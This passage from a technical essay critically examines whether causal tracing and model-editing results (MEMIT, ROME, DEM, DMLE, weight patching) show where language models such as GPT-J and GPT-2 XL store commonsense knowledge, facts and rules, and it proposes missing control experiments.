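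The researchers traced 100 items from each relation, 2,300 in all, and took the three highest-scoring layers for each item as the places where its knowledge is stored. These were mostly front and middle layers for the MLP, but were spread over most of the network for attention. The researchers also replaced "PersonX" with various people's names, to remove anything the model associates with a particular name, and the knowledge was still spread over both kinds of layer. They concluded that commonsense knowledge is dispersed, unlike encyclopedic facts.

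### Could a concentrated store look dispersed?

"Dispersed" can mean either that each event is localized in a different layer or that each event depends a little on every layer. If one event depended only on layer 4, another only on layer 10 and a third only on layer 20, a map of all three would look scattered. It could look much the same if all three depended a little on every layer. Adding up the top three layers of many items doesn't distinguish the two cases.

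The map also does not show that restoration had any effect, because every item contributes its top three layers even if all its scores are nearly equal and the ranking is down to chance. In a model with 28 layers, like GPT-J, random ranking would put each layer in the top three for about 11% of items, producing an evenly scattered map.

Chance may well have played a large part. Huang and colleagues do not mention keeping only the items that the model answered correctly, and on their benchmark the answers of unedited GPT-J scored 14.5 out of 100 for similarity to the targets, while those of LLaMA-2 7B scored 18.7. If the traced items were typical, most clean runs produced nothing close to a target such as "live happily ever after", so the noise could remove little and restoration could recover little. Gupta and colleagues had got a chaotic map from pretrained GPT-2 XL for much the same reason.

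The amount of noise is another possible cause. One of the traced events is "PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent". In an earlier draft of the study, the restored token was always the last one in the event, but the published version omits this detail. Restoring that token in a low layer repairs "insolent" but leaves about a dozen other words damaged by the noise.

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that standard tracing identified no causal states in models that process images when noise was added to a span of image tokens and part of the question, even when ten layers were restored together. A modified procedure found clear effects in the early MLP layers of the same kind of model. An image takes up many more tokens than an ATOMIC event, so the comparison is loose, but the result shows that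 heavy noise can hide a real causal site.

Showing that events are more dispersed than facts would also require running a large set of facts through the same procedure. The published comparison of maps uses only one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for a single fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, was at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on which of three wordings the prompt used. A top-three map of many facts might therefore look fairly dispersed as well.

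### A similarity test with two opposite readings

Huang and colleagues checked their map by measuring how much each layer changes the vector that passes through it. They compared the vector entering the layer with the one leaving it. They also decoded both vectors into predictions and calculated the fraction of the 50 most probable words that the two had in common. They did this for 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense items.

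In describing the design, they take a similarity near zero to mean that the layer contributes a great deal. In discussing the results, they take it to mean that the layer contributes little. The choice reverses the findings for the MLP layers:

| If a similarity near zero means… | Facts depend mainly on… | Everyday events depend mainly on… |
|---|---|---|
| a large contribution | MLP layers outside the middle | front and middle MLP layers |
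| a small contribution | middle MLP layers | later MLP layers |

Each row agrees with one set of tracing results and contradicts the other. The top row fits the researchers' map of events, and the bottom row fits the usual traces of facts. So the test doesn't confirm the tracing results on either reading. For attention, the similarity was near zero in most layers for both facts and events, which gives no strong reason to think attention plays a special part in common sense.

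### An editor that picks new layers for each item

If each event has its own location, an editor should look for that location before changing any weights. Huang and colleagues built one called DEM (Dynamics-aware Editing Method). It runs the prompt through the model and computes the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving each layer at the prompt's last token:

$$\cos(h_{\text{in}},h_{\text{out}})=\frac{h_{\text{in}}\cdot h_{\text{out}}}{\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

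For example, an input of (3, 4) and an output of (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while the same input and an output of (4, −3) have a similarity of zero. DEM selects the three layers whose similarity is closest to zero. It then searches for MLP and attention outputs that would produce the target answer, and changes the output weights of both modules with a MEMIT-style update.

Cosine similarity isn't a causal test, because it is measured without removing or restoring anything. A layer can make a small change that later layers amplify. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the measure with the performance lost after removing a layer, across three models and ten tasks, and found that it was wrong about the layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases.

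A more basic difficulty may be that we should expect a cosine near zero by default if DEM uses a layer's own output, before the model adds it to the hidden state. Two unrelated vectors of about 4,000 numbers, the size used in GPT-J, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A low value would then mean only that the layer's output points in a direction unrelated to its input, whether or not that output is useful.

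DEM still edited better than the alternatives. These are the results for GPT-J, with GPT-4 rating the similarity between the model's answers and the targets:

| | Efficacy | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 |
| PMET | 56.8 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |

PMET is a method related to MEMIT that changes MLP weights in a fixed set of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Efficacy here means similarity to the target on the edited prompt, so it isn't comparable with the share of corrected mistakes on PEP3k. In LLaMA-2 7B, DEM outperformed PMET by similar margins, scoring 62.2 versus 58.7 on efficacy and 43.4 versus 27.7 on the commonsense score.

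The "commonsense score" is narrower than its name suggests, because it tests the edited event with a name such as "James" or "David" in place of "PersonX". DEM's search for the new outputs already includes random name changes, so DEM is partly optimized for this test. An unedited model should do well on the benchmark's specificity score, which is meant to measure locality, but unedited GPT-J scores 9.4 and DEM scores 50.3. In the published sample item, the prompts about other events have the same answer as the edit, which would explain why editing raises the score. It also means that the results show little about the side effects of editing.

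### How much do the attention edits contribute?

The most direct evidence on dispersal comes from switching off parts of DEM in GPT-J:

| Version of DEM | Efficacy | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| No choice of layers for each item | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| No attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| No MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |

Without MLP edits, efficacy is only 4.3 points above that of the unedited model. Without attention edits, it falls by just 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the attention layers as crucial for editing commonsense knowledge. Their numbers suggest that nearly all of the useful change takes place in the MLP layers, or at least that this kind of update works much better there. (They list the fall in the commonsense score without attention edits as 0.6, but the two scores differ by 1.6.)

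Work on encyclopedic facts has found gains of a similar size. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu and colleagues divide each edit between MLP and attention in proportion to each component's effect in causal tracing, which gives attention 30% of the update in Qwen2.5-7B and 10% in Mistral 7B. Their editor's edit success on ZsRE questions was 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than MEMIT's, depending on the model and the number of edits.

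In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on each attention head after a MEMIT edit to distinguish the new facts from the old ones. Classifiers on the best heads were about 80% accurate. Adding a learned correction to those heads raised the measures of how strongly the model prefers the right answer by about 10%. Attention can therefore help with ordinary facts too, so a gain of 1.8 points on events doesn't distinguish common sense from them. An editor can also do well on commonsense knowledge without changing attention. AlphaEdit, which changes only MLP weights, scored highest in Reddy and Kuo's tests, which used household knowledge from a later version of ATOMIC.

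Choosing layers for each item looks more useful, since it accounts for 10.2 points of the commonsense score, but the fixed layers may have been a poor choice for this data. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the single layer that works best on average does about as well as the best layer for each edit, found by trying them all. The equivalent test on CKEBench would compare DEM with the best fixed set of three layers. If the fixed set did about as well, DEM's success would no longer be evidence that every event has its own location.

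### Formulas, descriptions and worked examples

General rules allow a cleaner experiment, because one rule can appear in several forms while its content stays the same. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics. For the geometric mean, they traced prompts for a formula (√(a × b)), a description ("taking the nth root of the product") and a worked instance (the geometric mean of 3, 9 and 27, which is 9).

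They added noise to the rule's name, here "geometric mean", restored MLP states one layer at a time and measured the probability of the target. In all four models the effect was strongest at the last token of the name, but its depth depended on the form:

| Model | Number of layers | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for worked instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 3–5 | 12–14 |
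| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 7–9 | 15–16 |

This pattern is more convincing than the scattered results for events because the models agree on it. However, the 1,000 traced prompts for each form are 200 prompts repeated five times. Repetition can average out the random noise in the embeddings, but it adds no new rules. Treating the prompts as 1,000 independent cases would make the error bars about 2.2 times too narrow. The traces also cover only MLP states, so they can't show whether attention carries part of a rule.

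Wang and colleagues interpret the two peaks as different places where the model stores different forms of the rule. Their sample prompts make this harder to accept. The description prompt begins "The geometric mean can be described as", and the instance prompt begins "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". The prompts differ only after "mean", so the model's state at that word is the same in both at every layer. The model therefore can't be retrieving a description there for one prompt and preparing a calculation for the other.

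Later tokens use that state differently depending on the question. The middle layers might always add information about how to calculate a geometric mean, even though only the numerical question needs it. Or, for the numerical question, the model might draw on the word "mean" later, after it has processed the three numbers. In either case, the calculation itself does not take place at the peak.

The models also may not have learned the rules. In the study's sample outputs, unedited GPT-J gives the formula for the geometric mean as "a x b", without the square root, and gives that of 3 and 4 as 3.5, which is the ordinary average. The researchers do not mention restricting the traces to prompts that the model answered correctly.

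### What does editing at two sites add?

To test whether the two depths matter, Wang and colleagues edited false versions of the rules into the models, such as √(a + b) for the geometric mean. Their editor, DMLE (Distributed Multi-Layer Editing), makes one MEMIT-style update in the early layers for the formula and description together, and another in the middle layers for the worked instance. After this edit, GPT-J applied the false rule to 12 and 13, which were not in the edit, and answered 5. The change was not confined to its target, since GPT-J also began to talk about the geometric mean when asked for the arithmetic mean.

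Averaged over the four models, DMLE beat the strongest competing method by 13.91 percentage points on applying the rule to numerical instances and by 50.19 points on "rule understanding", which measures consistency across the three forms. The competitors edited one form at a time, however, so they had less information about the new rule. A further experiment separates this advantage from the choice of layers by editing all three forms in the same fixed layers:

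| | Qwen2-7B, instances | Qwen2-7B, understanding | LLaMA-3-8B, instances | LLaMA-3-8B, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest competitor | 50.58 | 29.13 | 38.58 | 28.00 |
| All three forms, same layers | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| DMLE | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

In Qwen2-7B, rule understanding rises by 58.50 points, and 53.37 of these come from editing all three forms, regardless of which layers are edited. The instance score rises by 14 points, but only when the instance is edited in its own layers. LLaMA-3-8B shows the same pattern with smaller gains. Localization therefore explains little of the gain in rule understanding, though it may explain much of the gain in the instance score.

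Even the gain on instances may come from editing the forms in separate layers, whether or not those layers match the traced depths. The three forms name the same rule, so their keys in an MLP layer are likely to be similar, and MEMIT has trouble storing different values under similar keys. Moving one form to any other layers would reduce this conflict. Editing instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones would test this explanation. If this swapped version did as well as DMLE, the gain would be due to the separation rather than the traced depths.

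### How far do rules resemble common sense?

Mathematical rules and common sense both apply to cases that nobody has listed. Someone who knows what people can swallow can rule out a desk or a piano without having read about either, just as someone who knows the formula for the geometric mean can calculate it for new numbers. In other respects, the rules in this study are more like encyclopedic facts. Each has a name that the experimenter can damage, a standard textbook wording and one correct answer. Common sense usually has no name and has many exceptions.

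Plausibility statements peaked a tenth to a quarter of the way up GPT-2 XL. That is closer to the depth for formulas and descriptions than to the depth for worked instances, which peak about halfway up GPT-J, although a statement like "A man swallows a desk" is also a particular case of a general truth, in this case about swallowing. The comparison is rough because the models and their training differ, but it suggests that the middle-layer peak has more to do with arithmetic than with applying general knowledge to a case.

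A direct test would trace the same commonsense knowledge in one model as a general statement ("People can swallow furniture") and as an instance ("A man swallows a desk"). Both take a True-or-False answer, and the noise would be added to a short phrase in each. If the instances still peaked later than the general statements, the split found for rules would extend to common sense.

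## Does a successful edit show where commonsense knowledge is stored?

A successful edit shows that the edited weights can control a plausibility judgment, but not that they stored the knowledge behind it before the edit. Edits to encyclopedic facts work at almost any layer, including layers where causal tracing finds little effect. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the best layers to edit often differ from those where the traced effect peaks. Their evidence is compatible with the early MLP layers storing commonsense knowledge, but also with those layers being only a convenient place to intervene.

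### The missing premise

The argument for storage has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Restoring the model's state at a particular word and layer recovers its judgment.
2. Editing the MLP weights in that layer, so that they give a new output at that word, changes the judgment.
3. Therefore, those weights store the knowledge behind the judgment.

There is reasonable evidence for both premises in the early layers of the base-finetuned GPT-2 models. But the conclusion follows only if editing works only, or at least best, where the knowledge is stored. This unstated premise is the weakest step in the argument, because MEMIT searches for any state that makes the model answer "True" to "Soil absorbs oil", regardless of where the model's old answer came from.

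The first premise is also about states, so it doesn't directly support a conclusion about weights. Restoring the state at "oil" after layer 12 also restores what the lower layers added, so it can recover the judgment even if layer 12's weights contribute nothing.

Restoring a layer's output can recover the answer even when the model doesn't need that layer's weights, because another layer may supply the same fact. For example, if layers 4 and 10 can each supply the fact that a desk is too big to swallow, restoring either layer's output recovers the answer, but deleting only one layer's weights does no harm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that how much a restored activation recovers is generally unrelated to how much the model needs the corresponding weights. It also reports a small-scale case in a trained network where restoring one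 site was more than enough to flip the answer, but removing that site's weights left most answers correct.

### Do facts edit best where tracing finds them?

Hase and colleagues tested the missing premise on 652 encyclopedic facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and recorded the share of the lost probability that each layer recovered. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, at nine depths from layer 1 to layer 28, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

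$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and its rewrite score there. The correlation would be positive if edits worked best where tracing locates a fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. They also predicted the rewrite scores at all the layers together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

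The 0.1-point gain is less striking than it looks because there was little variance left for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. If the score there was close to zero, as the published prediction errors suggest, the difference between that layer and the other eight would alone account for about 94% of the variance. The regression therefore mostly shows that edits to the last layer work poorly.

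This weakens the regression as a test of tracing, but it also weakens the storage argument, because if an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing also added little where there was more variation to explain. For MEMIT, the edited layers explained 67.7% of the variance, and tracing added 0.1 percentage points. For ROME's scores on paraphrased prompts, the figures were 27.9% and 2.4 points.

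Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because most facts might be spread across so many layers that every edit changes part of them. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these 74 facts. Hase and colleagues also found the same general pattern in GPT-2 XL, one of the two models that Gupta and colleagues edited.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what the model has accumulated over five or ten other layers.

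### Fact Forcing

To find a task for which tracing does help, Hase and colleagues varied what the edit had to achieve. The last column gives the largest gain in explained variance from adding the tracing effect, across ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning:

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | clean | raise a false answer | 0.2 points |
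| Tracing Reversal | clean | raise the answer the model gives under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | clean | lower the correct answer | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | clean | raise the correct answer | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | noisy | raise the correct answer | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing adds the same noise to the subject as causal tracing does, then edits the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. If the noise hides "The Space Needle", the edited model must still produce "Seattle". Such an edit isn't needed in practice, but it closely resembles the effect of restoring a state during tracing.

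Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy prompt, because the other variants use different target answers and either raise or lower a probability, yet don't produce the same gain. They interpret this to mean that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows which states carry the information missing from a damaged prompt, while editing requires finding where a change will best alter the answer to an undamaged one.

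Even in Fact Forcing, the gain was 2.7 to 3.2 points for fine-tuning but only 0.9 for MEMIT and 0.3 for ROME. Correcting "Soil absorbs oil" is not a Fact Forcing problem, because the prompt is clean and the model answers it wrongly. Still, Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. Their result is a reason to check whether the traced and edited layers match for common sense, but it can't replace that check.

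### The match in the commonsense results

Gupta and colleagues' tables allow a rough check. For PEP3k, they list the layer where the average indirect effect (AIE) peaks and the layers that gave the best edit on the Edit Validation Set:

| Model | Word | Peak AIE | Best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | subject | 5 | 1–5 |
| GPT-2 XL | verb | 5 | 6–8 |
| GPT-2 XL | object | 12 | 3–5 |
| GPT-2 Large | subject | 8 | 4–8 |
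| GPT-2 Large | verb | 4 | 4–8 |
| GPT-2 Large | object | 12 | 1–5 |

The subject edits match the traces, since both end at the peak, as MEMIT's usual rule prescribes. The verb edits nearly match. In Large, the best window starts at the peak, and in XL, it starts one layer above the peak, so the XL window shares no layers with the one MEMIT's rule would select.

For the object, the best edit in both models stops seven layers below the tracing peak. Tracing ten MLP layers at once blurs the peak, but not enough to explain this gap, because a ten-layer window centred on layer 12 covers only about layers 8 to 17. The search included windows around the object's peak, but editing windows near the bottom of the network worked better. The traces did show a small extra peak in those initial layers, but their strongest signal was not where editing worked best.

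The object results therefore count against the premise that editing works best where the traced effect is highest. They do not refute the trace, because a change at layers 3 to 5 passes through layer 12 on its way to the answer. The state at layer 12 can strongly affect the answer even if editing works best at lower layers.

The closer matches for the subject and verb are weaker evidence than they look, because the search for these words stayed close to the traced peaks. The best edit it found would therefore be near the peak whether or not the peak matters. Nobody tried editing the subject at layers 20 to 24 or the verb at layers 35 to 37.

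Gupta and colleagues give no scores for most of the windows that lost, so it is unclear how much the choice of layers mattered. When they tested other settings, they edited the verb in GPT-2 Large at layers 2 to 6 instead of 4 to 8, and the model got 281 of the 306 validation statements right, compared with 287 for the best window. Six statements is a small difference for a search that also tuned other settings on the same data. The edit probably works over a fairly broad range of low layers, and the best window may have won partly by chance.

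The traces also don't predict which word is best to edit. In GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, the object had the highest AIE, but editing at the verb worked best.

### Tracing the model again after the edit

Gupta and colleagues offer further evidence for the link between tracing and editing. After correcting GPT-2 XL's mistakes on the PEP3k Edit Validation Set, they traced the corrected statements. When they added noise to the verb, the AIE at the verb's last token reached 0.468 in the verb-edited model, compared with 0.200 in the repair-finetuned model. They conclude that localization improves at the edited location.

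Given how MEMIT works, we should expect the higher figure regardless of where the model stores commonsense knowledge. For "Soil absorbs oil", the edited weights produce the correction in response to the activation pattern at "absorbs". Adding noise to that word disrupts the pattern, and restoring the clean state brings the correction back, so the second trace finds the signal that the edit introduced.

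Confidence could also account for part of the difference. The invented probabilities below are for "True" after a corrected statement:

| | Verb edit | Repair-finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| With noise on the verb | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| With the verb's state restored | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Indirect effect | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Total effect | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Share recovered | 82% | 80% |

The indirect effects are close to the published ones, yet restoring the verb's state recovers almost the same share of the lost probability in both models. The edited model started with a higher probability, so it could fall further. Gupta and colleagues do not report the total effects needed to rule this out.

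They also found larger effects in the edited model when they damaged the subject or the object. The subject result is easy to explain, because noise on "Soil" also changes the state at "absorbs", which comes later. The object result is harder to explain, because noise on "oil" leaves the correction at "absorbs" intact. The edited model might be more confident, or the edited weights might have side effects on the object's own state. Either way, a larger effect after an edit is poor evidence of where the knowledge was before it.

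*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an edit could work without changing any stored knowledge. It shows that changing an activation along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit, and that such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This is a route through the network that can affect the answer but that the model does not normally use for the information in question. The paper suggests that this is why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that did not seem to contain them.

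A simple test would be to edit a mistake into the model. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly labels "A man swallows a desk" as false. An experimenter could use a verb edit to make it answer "True", then trace the statement again. If the AIE at "swallows" rose to around 0.47, the rise would be a sign of editing and not of common sense, because the edited answer is false.

### Good edits in random places

Hase and colleagues compared layers within one family of editing methods. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how strong the evidence from editing could be if the experimenter found the best possible edit at each site. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier research had used linear probes to find heads that distinguish true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to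 the outputs of the 16 best heads.

With that simple method, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, many of which had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to favour truthful answers. At the chosen heads, the trained edit did about as well as training the output weights of all the attention heads, but so did trained edits at many of the random sets. They also tried single heads. Out of 24 picked at random, they found five where editing just that head worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

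The results concern attention heads and written answers, so they do not transfer directly to MLP layers and True-or-False labels. The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to plausibility judgments. But MEMIT also searches for a state that gives the desired answer, and the better such a search is, the less its success depends on what the site contained before.

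### The same methods applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that editing works similarly on grammar and on facts, which one might not expect if it revealed stores of knowledge about the world. They applied a method that had previously linked facts to a few MLP neurons to agreement between words such as "these" and "students". In BERT, one neuron stood out for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". By three measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts.

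Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often appears before plural nouns. The neuron seems to track word co-occurrence more than a rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons also had a modest effect, changing the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases.

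ROME's edits had stronger but very narrow effects. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", it also wrote "The authors near the dancers is". But it still used "are" when the subject of an otherwise identical sentence was "the pilots". Similarly, after an edit closer to common sense made the model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

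They conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words follow which, and not knowledge. The plausibility edits fit this conclusion because they carry over poorly when a synonym replaces the edited word. However, a narrow edit does not prove that the original knowledge was equally narrow. An editing method can attach a correction to the single word "absorbs" even in a model that understands absorption broadly.

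Grammar and facts differ more in their causal traces than in their edits. For grammar, Niu and colleagues could not distinguish an early site from a late one. They say that many individual facts also lack a clear division, so a trace with two distinct sites is not a reliable sign of factual knowledge. The grammar results mainly show that successful editing is not specific to one kind of knowledge. MLP layers could still store both grammar and facts.

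### Patching weights instead of activations

A claim about storage is a claim about weights, so it makes sense to test weights directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, start with two models of the same design, a pretrained one and a version trained further to follow instructions. They give both the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the trained model into the pretrained one, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes:

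$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F(\text{pretrained, with copied weights})-F(\text{pretrained})}{F(\text{trained})-F(\text{pretrained})}$$

*F* measures how closely an internal state matches the direction associated with following the instruction. As a made-up example, suppose *F* is 0.20 in the pretrained model and 0.70 in the trained one. If copying one component from the trained model into the pretrained one raises *F* to 0.30, that component recovers 20% of the gap.

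For instructions such as writing in English capitals, activation patching (copying activations) in Llama-3.2-3B pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching (copying weights) pointed more to MLP neurons in the shallow layers. The top-ranked components overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the pretrained model restored little of it. Copying the shallow neurons' weights restored much more.

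Sun and colleagues infer that the heads gather and pass on a signal that the neurons help create. When they traced back from the heads to the components that supply them, they found many of the same neurons. A component can therefore look essential in activation patching without being where the model learned the behaviour. Their evidence covers six instruction-following tasks, chosen because the internal direction was clear enough to measure. It doesn't establish that heads and neurons have the same roles in common sense.

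The method would suit Gupta and colleagues' models because pretrained and base-finetuned GPT-2 XL are such a pair. An experimenter could copy the MLP weights of layers 2 to 6 from the base-finetuned model into the pretrained one and measure how far accuracy on PEP3k rises from about 51% towards 77%. Both models would need the same prompt for a fair comparison. If copying those layers recovered most of the gap, base-finetuning probably added something important there. If copying higher layers recovered it instead, the early site would more likely reflect processing that GPT-2 had already learned.

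Neither outcome would fully locate common sense, because weight patching detects only differences between two models. It would miss any knowledge of paintballs that both models have kept unchanged since pretraining.

### What can be said for localization?

The best reply to Hase and colleagues is that an editing method needs the right region, not the best layer for each fact. They mainly asked whether differences in tracing results between facts predict differences in editing success. Tracing can fail to predict these differences and still correctly identify a region where edits work well on average. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

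Park and Jo provide good evidence for this reply. They moved a four-layer MEMIT window through the whole network, one layer at a time, and compared the success of the edits with the traces. In LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.98. In Dream, another diffusion model, it was only 0.33, because edits also worked in layers above those that tracing had identified. Yet in both models, disabling MLP layers gave nearly the same map as tracing, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. Tracing therefore seems to correctly identify the layers that recall the facts, even when edits to other layers also work.

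Noise in the traces may also hide a real relationship between individual facts and layers. With *KnowledgeDebugger*, the traced layer for the Space Needle's location moved from 18 to 14 when the prompt changed from "is located in downtown" to "You can find". If the traced layer depends this much on wording, its correlation with anything else will shrink towards zero.

The fault may also lie with causal tracing rather than with localization in general. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer. It reports that edits guided by causal tracing change a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components. It argues that this makes the edits less robust, which implies that more accurate localization would improve them.

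*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* partly supports the reply. Layers chosen by causal tracing beat randomly chosen ones, though a gradient-based method usually did better still. However, the best layers depended on the model and hardly at all on the dataset. In GPT-2 XL, editing every ZsRE fact at one fixed layer succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. If one layer suits nearly everything, its success with plausibility statements may reflect a general property of GPT-2 more than anything specific to common sense.

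There is decent evidence that tracing finds a useful region for encyclopedic facts. The evidence is much weaker for common sense, because the object edits worked best outside the region around the main peak and nobody has tested most of the network.

### The controls that are missing

The most useful addition would be a full sweep of the layers, like Park and Jo's. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a three-layer window has 46 possible positions. Sweeping the subject, verb and object would therefore take 138 sets of edits, and the learning rate would need tuning at each position. The sweep should also include a word that the traces did not single out, such as the "a" before "paintball". If edits at layers 30 to 32, or at "a", corrected as many mistakes with as few side effects as the early-layer edits, success in the early layers would be no evidence that the knowledge is stored there. If success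 dropped sharply outside the region the traces singled out, the case for localization would be much stronger.

Correlating the tracing effect with the rewrite score across individual statements would need a different design from Gupta and colleagues' edits. They edited statements that the model got wrong, but a trace needs a statement that it gets right. An experimenter could instead edit correct answers into wrong ones, as Hase and colleagues did with facts. PEP3k's Edit Validation Set has 236 suitable statements for GPT-2 XL. The experimenter could trace each one, reverse its label with a separate edit at each layer, and compare the two measures. With 236 statements, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.065, so a correlation as weak as −0.13 would be detectable.

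Researchers should also run the same sweep of edits on encyclopedic facts, using a GPT-2 XL trained to label them True or False. If those edits also worked best somewhere in layers 1 to 8, the location would depend more on the model and the answer format than on whether the knowledge is commonsense.
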